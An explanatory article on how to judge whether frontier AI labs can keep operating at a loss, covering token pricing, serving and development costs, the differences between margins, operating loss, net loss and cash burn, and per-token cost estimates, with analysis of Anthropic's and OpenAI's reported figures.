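# Can an AI lab keep running frontier models at a loss? How to judge its costs, funding and accounts

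## What a frontier lab spends money on, and what "at a loss" can mean

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of a larger one, that develops the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are companies, while Google DeepMind is a unit of Google. Developing a model takes months of work on very large numbers of specialised chips. Running the finished model to answer users, called serving or inference, takes more of these chips for as long as people use it.

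For most of their history, frontier labs have spent more than their customers paid them, and investors, suppliers or a parent company have covered the difference. Outsiders can't easily judge how long this can last, partly because "at a loss" can mean several things. A lab may lose money on every answer it sells, make money on answers but lose it overall because it is paying to develop its next model, or report a loss only because of accounting charges that involve no cash.

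### How a lab charges for its models

Labs measure and price the use of a model in tokens. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) defines a token as a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Tokens the model writes (output) cost more than tokens it reads (input). Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for its Opus 5.5 model, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. A customer who gives Opus 200,000 tokens of documents and gets back a 10,000-token report pays 80 cents for the input and 20 cents for the output, or one dollar in total. The same job costs 50 cents on the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and $2.50 on Fable 5.1, before discounts for repeated input and for work that can wait.

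This is metered access, and the bill rises with use. It can rise quickly when a model works as an agent, because the model may call itself many times while it reads files, edits them and tests the result. A subscriber instead pays a fixed monthly fee ($20 for Claude Pro, $100 or $200 for the larger Max plans) and may use the model up to some limit, so the lab's revenue per token depends on how much the subscriber uses. Sacra puts metered use at 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%.

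Free users pay nothing, so the lab covers the cost of their computing. It hopes that some of them will subscribe later, or that advertisers will pay to reach them. OpenAI has tested advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

When another company sells a lab's model, it may keep part of what the customer pays. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers, and more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of the three companies or earns through each.

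Labs also spend money on serving their models, mostly on chips, the buildings that house them and electricity. Many labs rent this capacity from cloud companies. Anthropic typically contracts for it 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, where payments begin when the planes arrive, whether or not they carry passengers. The cost of serving a token therefore depends on how busy the chips are as well as on the model. Ordering late is also expensive. Using the company's prospectus, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts.

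Labs also spend money on development compute, the computing they use for research and for training new models. The final training runs behind released models are a small part of it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and basic research. Staff, sales and marketing, and general overheads make up the remainder of a lab's spending.

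Epoch AI has also worked out how spending breaks down at Anthropic and at two smaller labs from China, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The percentages below are shares of total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
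| Total expenses | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Serving | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Spent per dollar of revenue | $2.16 | $5.92 | $11.56 |

On these figures, for every dollar that customers paid Anthropic in 2025, the company spent about 60 cents on serving, 91 cents on development compute and 64 cents on staff and everything else. Customers covered less than half. (In Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, a short commentary on the same data, expenses are two to three times revenue at all three companies. The table bears that out only for Anthropic.)

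Serving costs rise with use, but a lab must pay for experiments and training runs however few customers it has. Z.ai, with $27 million of revenue, spent about twenty times as much on development compute as on serving. At Anthropic, a larger lab, the ratio was one and a half to one.

Epoch estimated the Anthropic column from December 2025 press reports, which gave a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and a gross margin of 40%. It treated the other 60% of revenue as serving cost, although cost of revenue usually includes other things. Anthropic later disclosed a 2025 operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), so its total expenses must have passed $12.5 billion.

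Epoch's compute estimate has held up better. Sacra's figures show that Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, and the fourth-quarter ratio of revenue to compute in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) implies roughly $3 billion more. The total for the year is about $7.3 billion, compared with Epoch's $6.8 billion. Compute was still more than half of all spending, though closer to 55% than to the 70% in the table. Since then, revenue has grown much faster than compute spending. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 57 cents on serving and development compute for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.60 in 2025.

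### Margins, losses and cash burn

Larkfield is an invented lab whose round numbers make the accounting easier to follow. In one year, its paying customers use a thousand trillion tokens at an average price of $10 per million, which brings in $10 billion. Each million tokens costs $4 to serve. Free users use half as many tokens as paying customers.

| Larkfield's year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
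| Serving paying customers | 4 |
| Serving free users | 2 |
| Cloud partners, payment processing, customer support | 1 |
| Development compute | 6 |
| Staff (half of it paid in shares) | 2 |
| Sales, marketing and overheads | 1 |
| Total running costs | 16 |

Larkfield's serving margin is the share of revenue left after paying only for the computing that serves users. It is 60% for paying customers and 40% when free users are included, so a quoted serving margin is unclear unless it comes with a note on whether free users are counted.

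Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting everything the company books as cost of revenue. Larkfield books the first three costs in the table this way, $7 billion in all, which gives it a gross margin of 30%. If its accountants moved the $2 billion for free users into marketing, its gross margin would rise to 50%, but it would have no more cash. Outsiders sometimes cannot calculate a company's gross margin. Anthropic, for example, reports a single figure for compute and infrastructure that covers more than serving, and Sacra warns that comparing this figure with revenue does not establish a gross margin.

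Operating loss is revenue minus all running costs, including model development, when the result is negative. Larkfield's is $6 billion.

Net loss is the final accounting loss, and it can be much larger than the operating loss because it includes losses from outside the company's operations. Suppose Larkfield has borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. During the year its valuation rises, and the shares it owes to the noteholders become worth $9 billion more. Under accounting rules, Larkfield must record that increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash. This brings its net loss for the year to $15 billion.

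Cash burn is the cash a business spends beyond what it receives from customers. Larkfield's operating loss of $6 billion includes $1 billion of staff pay in shares, which used no cash. The loss leaves out $2 billion that Larkfield paid in December for servers it will switch on next year, because that sum will enter running costs gradually over the years the lab uses them. Subtracting the $1 billion and adding the $2 billion gives a cash burn of $7 billion.

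Net loss, operating loss and cash flow can differ widely over the same period. According to Rijo, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Tully calculated that it took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in those six months, counting equipment purchases.

### Four questions to ask of any lab

Whether a lab can go on as it is breaks down into four questions:

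1. Does each token sell for more than it costs to serve?
2. Does revenue cover the cost of serving all users, including those who pay nothing?
3. Does revenue also cover the cost of developing models?
4. Does the lab have the cash to pay what it owes, when it owes it?

On average, Larkfield sells a million tokens for $10 and serves them for $4, but it loses money on some subscribers. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan who uses two million tokens a month costs $8 to serve. At five million tokens, the serving cost equals the fee, and at fifteen million it reaches $60.

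Larkfield's $10 billion in revenue also covers the $6 billion cost of serving all its users. More free use could change that, even if prices stayed the same. If free users consumed three and a half times as much, serving them would cost $7 billion, and serving everyone would cost $11 billion. Larkfield would then be losing money before paying any researchers, even though it still made $6 on every million tokens it sold.

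Larkfield's loss comes from development. It has $3 billion left after its cost of revenue, but development compute alone costs $6 billion. If it stopped buying development compute, it would break exactly even for a while. Business customers often use more than one lab's models, and Sacra describes them moving work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model does a job best. A lab that stopped developing models could therefore expect to lose revenue, though how soon is a matter of judgement.

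Larkfield's runway (how long its cash will last) depends on the contracts it has signed. If it ends the year with $20 billion in the bank and burns $7 billion a year, its runway is nearly three years. But Larkfield expects to grow and has contracted to pay $30 billion for computing next year, up from $12 billion. An increase of that size is plausible. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023.

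Another $3 billion of cash costs brings Larkfield's total payments for the year to $33 billion. If revenue doubles to $20 billion, it ends the year with about $6 billion left, after allowing for higher payments to cloud partners. If revenue stays at $10 billion, it runs out of money in the eleventh month. The three-year runway was calculated correctly, but from the wrong year's figures.

Larkfield could not solve this problem by using fewer chips, at least if its contracts resembled Anthropic's. Tully counted $630 billion of computing agreements in Anthropic's October filing, and 70% of that amount is non-cancellable. Anthropic's customers have not made a matching commitment. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company describing its revenue as "primarily consumption-based", and much of that revenue is not covered by long-term contracts.

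A new $30 billion investment would cover Larkfield's cash needs for the year, but it would not change the company's prices, free users or development costs.

### Who carries a lab, and who needs to know

Money to cover a shortfall comes from three kinds of backer. Outside investors buy shares or lend. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, offered the public about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Supplier-investors sell computing to a lab and also own part of it or lend to it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. About 81% of OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A parent or sister business can also fund a lab in the same group. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the labs that typically get their computing from within their own group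 are Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

Customers, creditors and investors need to know different things about a lab's finances. A business that has built a product on a lab's model should care most about whether the lab sells tokens below cost, because a lab that does will probably have to raise prices or tighten usage limits. Lenders, and the owners of data centres that the lab has promised to rent, depend on it having enough cash to pay them. Investors are betting that revenue will one day cover the cost of developing models as well as serving them.

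Regulators have some power over what companies disclose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires oil and gas producers to report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of producing a barrel. Strauss and O'Reilly want similar reporting for tokens. Anthropic's filings of October and early November 2026 gave neither the number of tokens it processed for customers nor its revenue and cost per token. Even with a prospectus of more than 400 pages, an outsider therefore has to estimate whether a token sells for more than it costs to serve.

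## Reading the lab's reported revenue and loss

Any test of a lab's prices or costs needs a revenue figure, and headlines often give several for the same company. In November 2026, a reader could find three correct figures for Anthropic's revenue: $81 billion (a run rate at the end of October), $17 billion (the three months to September) and $4.6 billion (the whole of 2025). There were also three correct figures for its profit or loss in the September quarter: an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion.

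An income statement runs from revenue for a stated period, through the operating result, to the net result. To use a headline figure, an outsider has to know which period it covers and which line it comes from.

### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is the amount that accounting rules allow a company to book for services it delivered during a period. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic multiplies its metered fees for the past 28 days by 13, then adds its monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If Larkfield, the invented lab with $10 billion of revenue, took $800 million in metered fees in the last 28 days of its year and $200 million in subscriptions in the last month, its run rate by this formula would be $12.8 billion.

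The faster a lab grows, the wider the gap between its run rate and its recognised revenue. In a funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) put its run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by August. Sacra puts it at $9 billion by the end of the year. Its recognised revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, about half the year-end run rate.

A lab can still report its run rate honestly, and a simple check is that four times a quarter's recognised revenue should be close to the run rate around the middle of that quarter. Fortune (2026) gave Anthropic's run rate as $47 billion in May 2026, and four times its second-quarter revenue is $46.2 billion. For the third quarter, the same calculation gives $67.8 billion, which lies between the $65 billion that Sacra gives for July and the $71 billion or so that Ehsan calculates for the end of September. Anthropic's run rates therefore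 agree with its accounts. Outsiders can't yet check the $81 billion run rate this way. If the run rate stayed at that level, quarterly revenue would be just over $20 billion.

The formula also magnifies unusual changes in revenue. An extra $100 million of metered use in one busy month adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. Anthropic warns investors that holidays can affect the figure, that no outside party has verified it, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

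### How much of the revenue may last

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic earned this money, but it can't expect more from customers it removes. It warned that tighter enforcement could affect growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). Its run rate may also include revenue from such customers. Anthropic gave no quarterly split (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the share is rising or falling.

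Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure usually compares a group of customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, so 900% means they now spend about nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times that of a year earlier. If the two measures are comparable, roughly three quarters of current revenue comes from customers who were already buying a year ago, and the rest from new ones.

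Spending can grow ninefold more easily from a low base. A customer that spent $1,000 on a trial in 2025 and $9,000 on a small project in 2026 has a retention rate of 900%. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, interprets the figure as customers spending more after starting small, and notes that many large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end. The measure describes the past year's growth and doesn't guarantee that customers will stay.

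Price changes also affect revenue. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Usage therefore grew faster than revenue.

### Sales through cloud marketplaces

When a cloud company sells Claude and keeps part of the price, Anthropic could book the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost (gross reporting), or book only the amount it receives as revenue (net reporting).

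Under US accounting rules, the choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the service before the customer receives it. A company is more likely to be the principal if it is responsible for making the service work, bears the risk of paying for capacity that nobody buys, and sets the price. If the lab is the principal, it reports gross revenue, which is everything the customer pays, but if the cloud company is the principal, the lab is in effect its supplier and reports only what the cloud company pays it.

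Suppose a customer pays $100 for Larkfield's model through a marketplace, the cloud company keeps $20, and serving the customer costs Larkfield $40.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, booked as a cost | $20 | none |
| Serving | $40 | $40 |
| Left over | $40 | $40 |
| Left over, as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

Larkfield has the same amount of money under either method, but its sales look larger with gross reporting and its margin looks better with net reporting.

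Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and large investors would look closely at the choice between gross and net reporting. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) that Anthropic reports gross. Marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or 48%. Anthropic has not disclosed what share its partners keep. If they kept a fifth, as in the Larkfield example, net reporting would have cut its revenue for the half-year to $14.7 billion, about 10% less, and left its operating loss of $693 million unchanged.

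An outsider should therefore check how each lab books these sales before comparing labs' revenues or calculating costs as a share of revenue. Labs may also wait longer to be paid for marketplace sales. According to Lorica, these sales made up 58% of the money customers owed Anthropic but 48% of its revenue, though rapid growth in marketplace sales near the end of the period could also explain the difference.

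### OpenAI's loss in 2025

OpenAI has not filed its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but parts of its audited 2025 accounts have leaked. The technology writer Ed Zitron published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified them.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
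| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss of the whole group | 8.84 | 60.35 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

Research and development was by far OpenAI's largest cost. More than half of it, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this was most likely for training models. If OpenAI had spent nothing on research and development, it would still have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion, instead of $20.92 billion.

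The net loss is three times as large, mainly because of a $41.55 billion accounting charge. In 2025 OpenAI converted from a non-profit into a for-profit company. According to the *Financial Times*, as reported by Gizmodo, investors held rights to convert their interests, and US accounting rules treat such rights as a liability. When the rights became more valuable, OpenAI had to record the increase as a loss, as Larkfield did with its convertible notes. The charge also covered warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price.

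Adding this charge to the operating loss gives $62.47 billion. Interest and other items reduced that by about $2.1 billion, leaving a loss of $60.35 billion for the whole group. This is the source of the $60 billion figure that some analysts, including Cape Fear Advisors, use.

Zitron's headline figure of $38.53 billion is the loss that remains after OpenAI assigned part of the group's loss to outside owners. When a company controls a business that it only partly owns, it reports all of that business's loss and then assigns part of it to the other owners. If Larkfield owned 70% of a subsidiary that lost $10 billion, it would include the full $10 billion in its group loss and then assign $3 billion to the holders of the other 30%. OpenAI assigned $17.87 billion to one class of outside owners and $3.95 billion to another. This entry divides the loss among the owners without reducing it, so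 the whole group's loss is $60.35 billion. Zitron describes the entry as removing costs, and found the equivalent 2024 entry unclear.

The operating loss is a better guide than either net loss to whether OpenAI's business is improving. It grew to about 2.4 times its 2024 level in 2025, while revenue grew to 3.5 times, so the operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 to $1.60. Zitron's comparison, in which losses rose nearly eightfold, uses the attributable net losses, and most of that rise came from the revaluation.

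A much smaller figure of about $8 billion also circulates, sometimes described as OpenAI's cash burn for the year. According to Gizmodo, the *Financial Times* got the figure from a person familiar with the company's finances, and it is the loss after removing costs that should occur only once. Cash burn is a different measure, although the two amounts may be close. Removing the revaluation and other non-operating items leaves the operating loss of nearly $21 billion, so the $8 billion figure must also exclude about $13 billion of operating costs.

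An earlier forecast has a similar gap. Fortune (2025) reported that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI told investors to expect about $22 billion of spending, $13 billion of sales and a $9 billion loss for the year. Sales almost exactly matched the forecast, but costs in the audited accounts were $12 billion higher. OpenAI may have overspent by that much, or the forecast may have left out non-cash costs, such as staff pay in shares. The $8 billion figure may leave them out too. OpenAI has not published a reconciliation of these figures, so the $8 billion is at best a rough guide to its cash needs. The audited $20.92 billion is a safer measure of how far the cost of running the business exceeded what customers paid.

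### Anthropic's results by quarter

Anthropic's figures come from its own filings. The 2025 totals are audited, because companies listing in the United States must include audited annual accounts. Rijo notes that the 2026 figures are unaudited. Anthropic also warns on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information is incomplete and may change.

The table below combines filed totals with calculated figures. The approximate compute figures come from Anthropic's growth rates and ratios, and several of the others come from subtracting one period from another. Compute means everything Anthropic books as compute and infrastructure, for both serving and developing models.

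| Period | Revenue, $ million | Compute, $ million | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 1,163 | about 2,300 | $2.01 | loss |
| July–September 2025 | 1,382 | about 2,050 | $1.48 | loss |
| October–December 2025 | 2,040 | about 3,000 | about $1.50 | loss |
| January–March 2026 | 4,731 | about 3,400 | $0.72 | −1,667 |
| April–June 2026 | 11,555 | about 5,600 | $0.48 | +974 |
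| July–September 2026 | 16,956 | 9,863 | $0.58 | −567 |

Anthropic made a profit in only one of the seven quarters since the start of 2025, the second quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

In the third quarter revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but running costs rose by $6.9 billion. Anthropic attributes the resulting loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its programme to match employees' donations.

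The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term capacity. Anthropic has not said how much less the same capacity would have cost under long contracts, but a price about 11% lower would have eliminated the operating loss. Removing the donation charge alone would have turned the loss into an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

But they should be treated differently in a forecast. Demand had exceeded the capacity Anthropic ordered in advance, so it bought the short-term capacity with cash, and it may have to do so again. Anthropic has not named the supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The monthly price of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX rose from $1.25 billion in June to about $3.1 billion at full delivery by October, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).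 At that price, a full quarter would cost about $9.3 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill for the third quarter.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out staff pay in shares and donations that use no cash. For the third quarter the calculation runs as follows:

| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −0.57 |
| Add back donation charge | about 2.0 |
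| Add back staff pay in shares (implied) | about 1.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 2.46 |

The adjusted profit is 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter, though in dollars it rose slightly from about $2.2 billion. It excludes the donation charge, so that charge can't explain the lower margin. Anthropic attributes the drop mainly to the short-term compute.

Adjusted profit is useful for comparing one quarter with the next, but it makes the business look more profitable than it is because it leaves out pay in shares. Staff would presumably want more cash if they received no shares, and each new share leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. An investor buying the shares should therefore count this pay as an expense, though a lender worried about next year's payments can reasonably ignore it.

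Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Over nine months, revaluations made up $94.3 billion of a $104.0 billion net loss. As at Larkfield, these charges arose because the company's valuation rose, from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the notes have in effect already turned into shares. Once they formally convert, Anthropic will owe nothing on them and the charges on them will stop.

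The revaluations and the $1.3 billion operating loss leave about $8.5 billion of the nine-month net loss unexplained, nearly all of it from the first half of the year. Short accounts of the filing tend to attribute the whole difference between the operating loss and the net loss to the notes.

Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, compared with an outflow of about $2 billion a year earlier. The $6.6 billion does not count spending on equipment, but it still shows why the $104 billion net loss is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

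### Zitron's case against the first profit

In May 2026, halfway through the second quarter, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic expected quarterly revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit. Anthropic had told investors during a funding round that it expected a profit of $559 million, according to Quartz (2026). The profit forecast left out staff pay in shares, as Analytics Drift's *Today's signal* noted.

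In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Zitron responded that the profit came from accounting rather than any improvement in the business. His main evidence was a contract under which Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into use. Those were two of the three months in which Anthropic expected to make a profit. Zitron argued that at the full fee, Anthropic's costs would again rise in line with its revenue. He also suspected that Anthropic might be booking customers' advance payments as revenue too early.

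The filed results were better than the forecast. Revenue was $11.6 billion, and operating profit was $974 million after deducting staff pay in shares. Adjusted profit, which is closer to the measure used in the forecast, was about $2.2 billion.

SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced fee for two months of the quarter and did not disclose the amount. The full price for those months would have been $2.5 billion. If the reduced fee was more than about 39% below that, paying in full would have turned Anthropic's $974 million operating profit into a loss. But Anthropic was also receiving less than the full capacity in those months, so counting the full fee would overstate the quarter's costs.

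The third quarter is a better test because the introductory months were over. As Zitron had predicted, the operating profit disappeared, and expensive short-term compute was a main cause. He was right to warn against treating one quarter as a turning point. The *Journal* had also reported that Anthropic might not stay profitable for the full year.

But the filed figures contradict his larger claim, that costs rise in line with revenue and nothing had changed. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue grew about twelvefold and compute spending less than fivefold. Anthropic spent 72 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If the reduced fee saved it the full $2.5 billion in the second quarter, which is an extreme assumption, it would have spent 70 cents without that saving, and the fee would explain nearly all of that quarter's improvement. But in the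 third quarter, with the introductory fee gone and $5.0 billion of short-term compute on its books, Anthropic spent 58 cents, still well below the first quarter's level.

Zitron said his suspicion about advance payments was a guess. A company that follows US accounting rules must treat an advance payment as something it owes until it delivers the service. Anthropic reported $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recognised at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion in June. It therefore doesn't recognise all its contract revenue upfront, but readers can't tell from these totals whether it recognises revenue from every contract at the right time. Zitron also guessed that Anthropic had cut back on training to make room for customers. Anthropic gives only a single figure for compute, which isn't enough to tell whether he is right.

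Zitron's remaining objections concern revenue. He took the run rates of $14 billion announced on February 12, $19 billion on March 3 and $30 billion on April 6, used them as the rates for January, February and March, and got $5.25 billion for the quarter. This was more than the reported $4.8 billion, though he allowed that differences in the periods might explain it. They largely do, because a run rate announced in mid-February partly reflects February's sales, so using it for January makes that month look too large. Straight lines drawn between the announced figures, starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025, give run rates of about $12.6 billion, $18.2 billion and $28.1 billion at the three month-ends. Dividing each by twelve and adding the results gives $4.9 billion, within 4% of the $4.73 billion that Anthropic later filed.

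Zitron gave most weight to a sworn statement from March 2026, in which Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a court that the company had earned revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date". Zitron thought this impossible to reconcile with sales of $4.5 billion in 2025 and two very strong months in 2026, which together would have brought the total above $7 billion by early March.

The audited accounts confirm the 2025 figure, at $4.6 billion, which rules out Zitron's suggestion that the run rates for that year might be imaginary. A likely explanation is that Rao's total stopped at the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, so its total sales would have passed $5 billion by the end of 2025 if it earned about $375 million or more in 2024. That is plausible, since it earned nearly $200 million in the last quarter of 2024. On this reading, Rao's words were accurate,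 but "to date" was misleading because the total was more than two months old.

### How leaked figures compared with the accounts

Zitron had to work from leaks because Anthropic had not yet filed anything. Outsiders also have to rely on leaks for OpenAI and most other labs. Three sets of leaked figures can now be compared with accounts to see how accurate they were.

| Figure | Leaked | Audited or filed |
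|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | $13 billion | $13.07 billion (audited) |
| OpenAI loss, 2025 | $9 billion | $20.92 billion operating loss (audited) |
| Anthropic revenue, second quarter 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion (unaudited) |
| Anthropic operating profit, second quarter 2026 | $559 million | $974 million (unaudited) |
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion (unaudited) |
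| Anthropic adjusted margin, third quarter 2026 | 11% | 15% (unaudited, company's own measure) |

The OpenAI figures and Anthropic's second-quarter figures were forecasts. Mowshowitz cites Bloomberg for the third-quarter figures, which appeared shortly before Anthropic filed its results.

Leaked revenue was within 6% of the accounts each time, but leaked profits and losses were much less reliable, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. This is partly because a small error in revenue or costs can cause a large error in profit. Anthropic's second-quarter profit was the difference between $11.6 billion of revenue and $10.6 billion of costs, so an error of 4% in either would change the profit by more than 40%. Definitions also vary, so a leaked "loss" may or may not include staff pay in shares, revaluations or outside owners' share of the loss.

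Three comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an outsider can use a leaked revenue figure in a rough estimate if it covers a stated period and is not a run rate. A leaked profit or loss is much weaker evidence unless the list of costs behind it is also available. The leaked OpenAI accounts include such a list, but they are only extracts. Without the notes that accompany full accounts, outsiders can't see how OpenAI decided which costs belong on which line.

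## Estimating what a token costs to serve

An outsider can estimate what a token costs to serve from what the machines cost and how many tokens they process:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × 1,000,000

Tokens per second is the machine's speed when it is fully busy. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves on average over the hours the lab pays for.

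Suppose a machine costs $24 an hour and can process 20,000 tokens a second. At full utilisation it processes 72 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.33. At 40% utilisation it processes 28.8 million tokens for the same $24, so a million tokens cost $0.83.

### A worked example with 2026 prices

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, runs public tests of how fast different machines serve models. Its *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives results from May 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips, and SemiAnalysis put the cost of owning and running each chip at $2.65 an hour.

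Renting costs more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median advertised prices for November 2026, calculated from cloud companies' listings. The B300, a chip of the same generation in a smaller server, cost $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 when customers reserved it for a longer term. The table applies all three hourly costs to the GB300's measured speeds, at full utilisation.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million, owned | Cost per million, reserved | Cost per million, on demand |
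|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11,056 | $0.07 | $0.13 | $0.23 |
| 26 | 6,812 | $0.11 | $0.20 | $0.38 |
| 37 | 1,920 | $0.38 | $0.73 | $1.35 |
| 73 | 139 | $5.30 | $10.10 | $18.70 |

At 40% utilisation every cost is two and a half times as high. The second row becomes $0.27, $0.51 and $0.95.

The same model on the same kind of chip can therefore cost from 7 cents to more than $18 per million tokens, depending on how fast each user gets an answer and what the lab pays for the machine. A quoted cost per token is of little use unless the speed and the machine's price are given with it.

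The cost per token also depends on which tokens are counted. SemiAnalysis counts prompt and answer tokens together, and eight out of nine tokens in this test are in the prompt. If it divided the whole cost by the answer tokens alone, the 11 cents in the second row would become 97 cents.

The hourly cost is often the weakest input, because one chip can have several prices. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning an H100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1.17 an hour for a very large cloud company, which depends partly on how many years the owner expects the chip to last. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an index of actual rentals from smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Sarı put the on-demand median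 at $3.92 in November.

Frontier labs rent computing capacity in bulk, mostly for several years at a time, so they probably pay less than the advertised prices. Capacity that a lab needs at short notice is an exception, as Anthropic's third quarter showed.

### What makes a token cheap or expensive

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from memory. One fetch can serve many users, so labs process requests in batches. On the GB200, the rack before the GB300, SemiAnalysis measured a cost of $18.72 per million tokens with one user at a time and 7 cents with 4,096 users at once.

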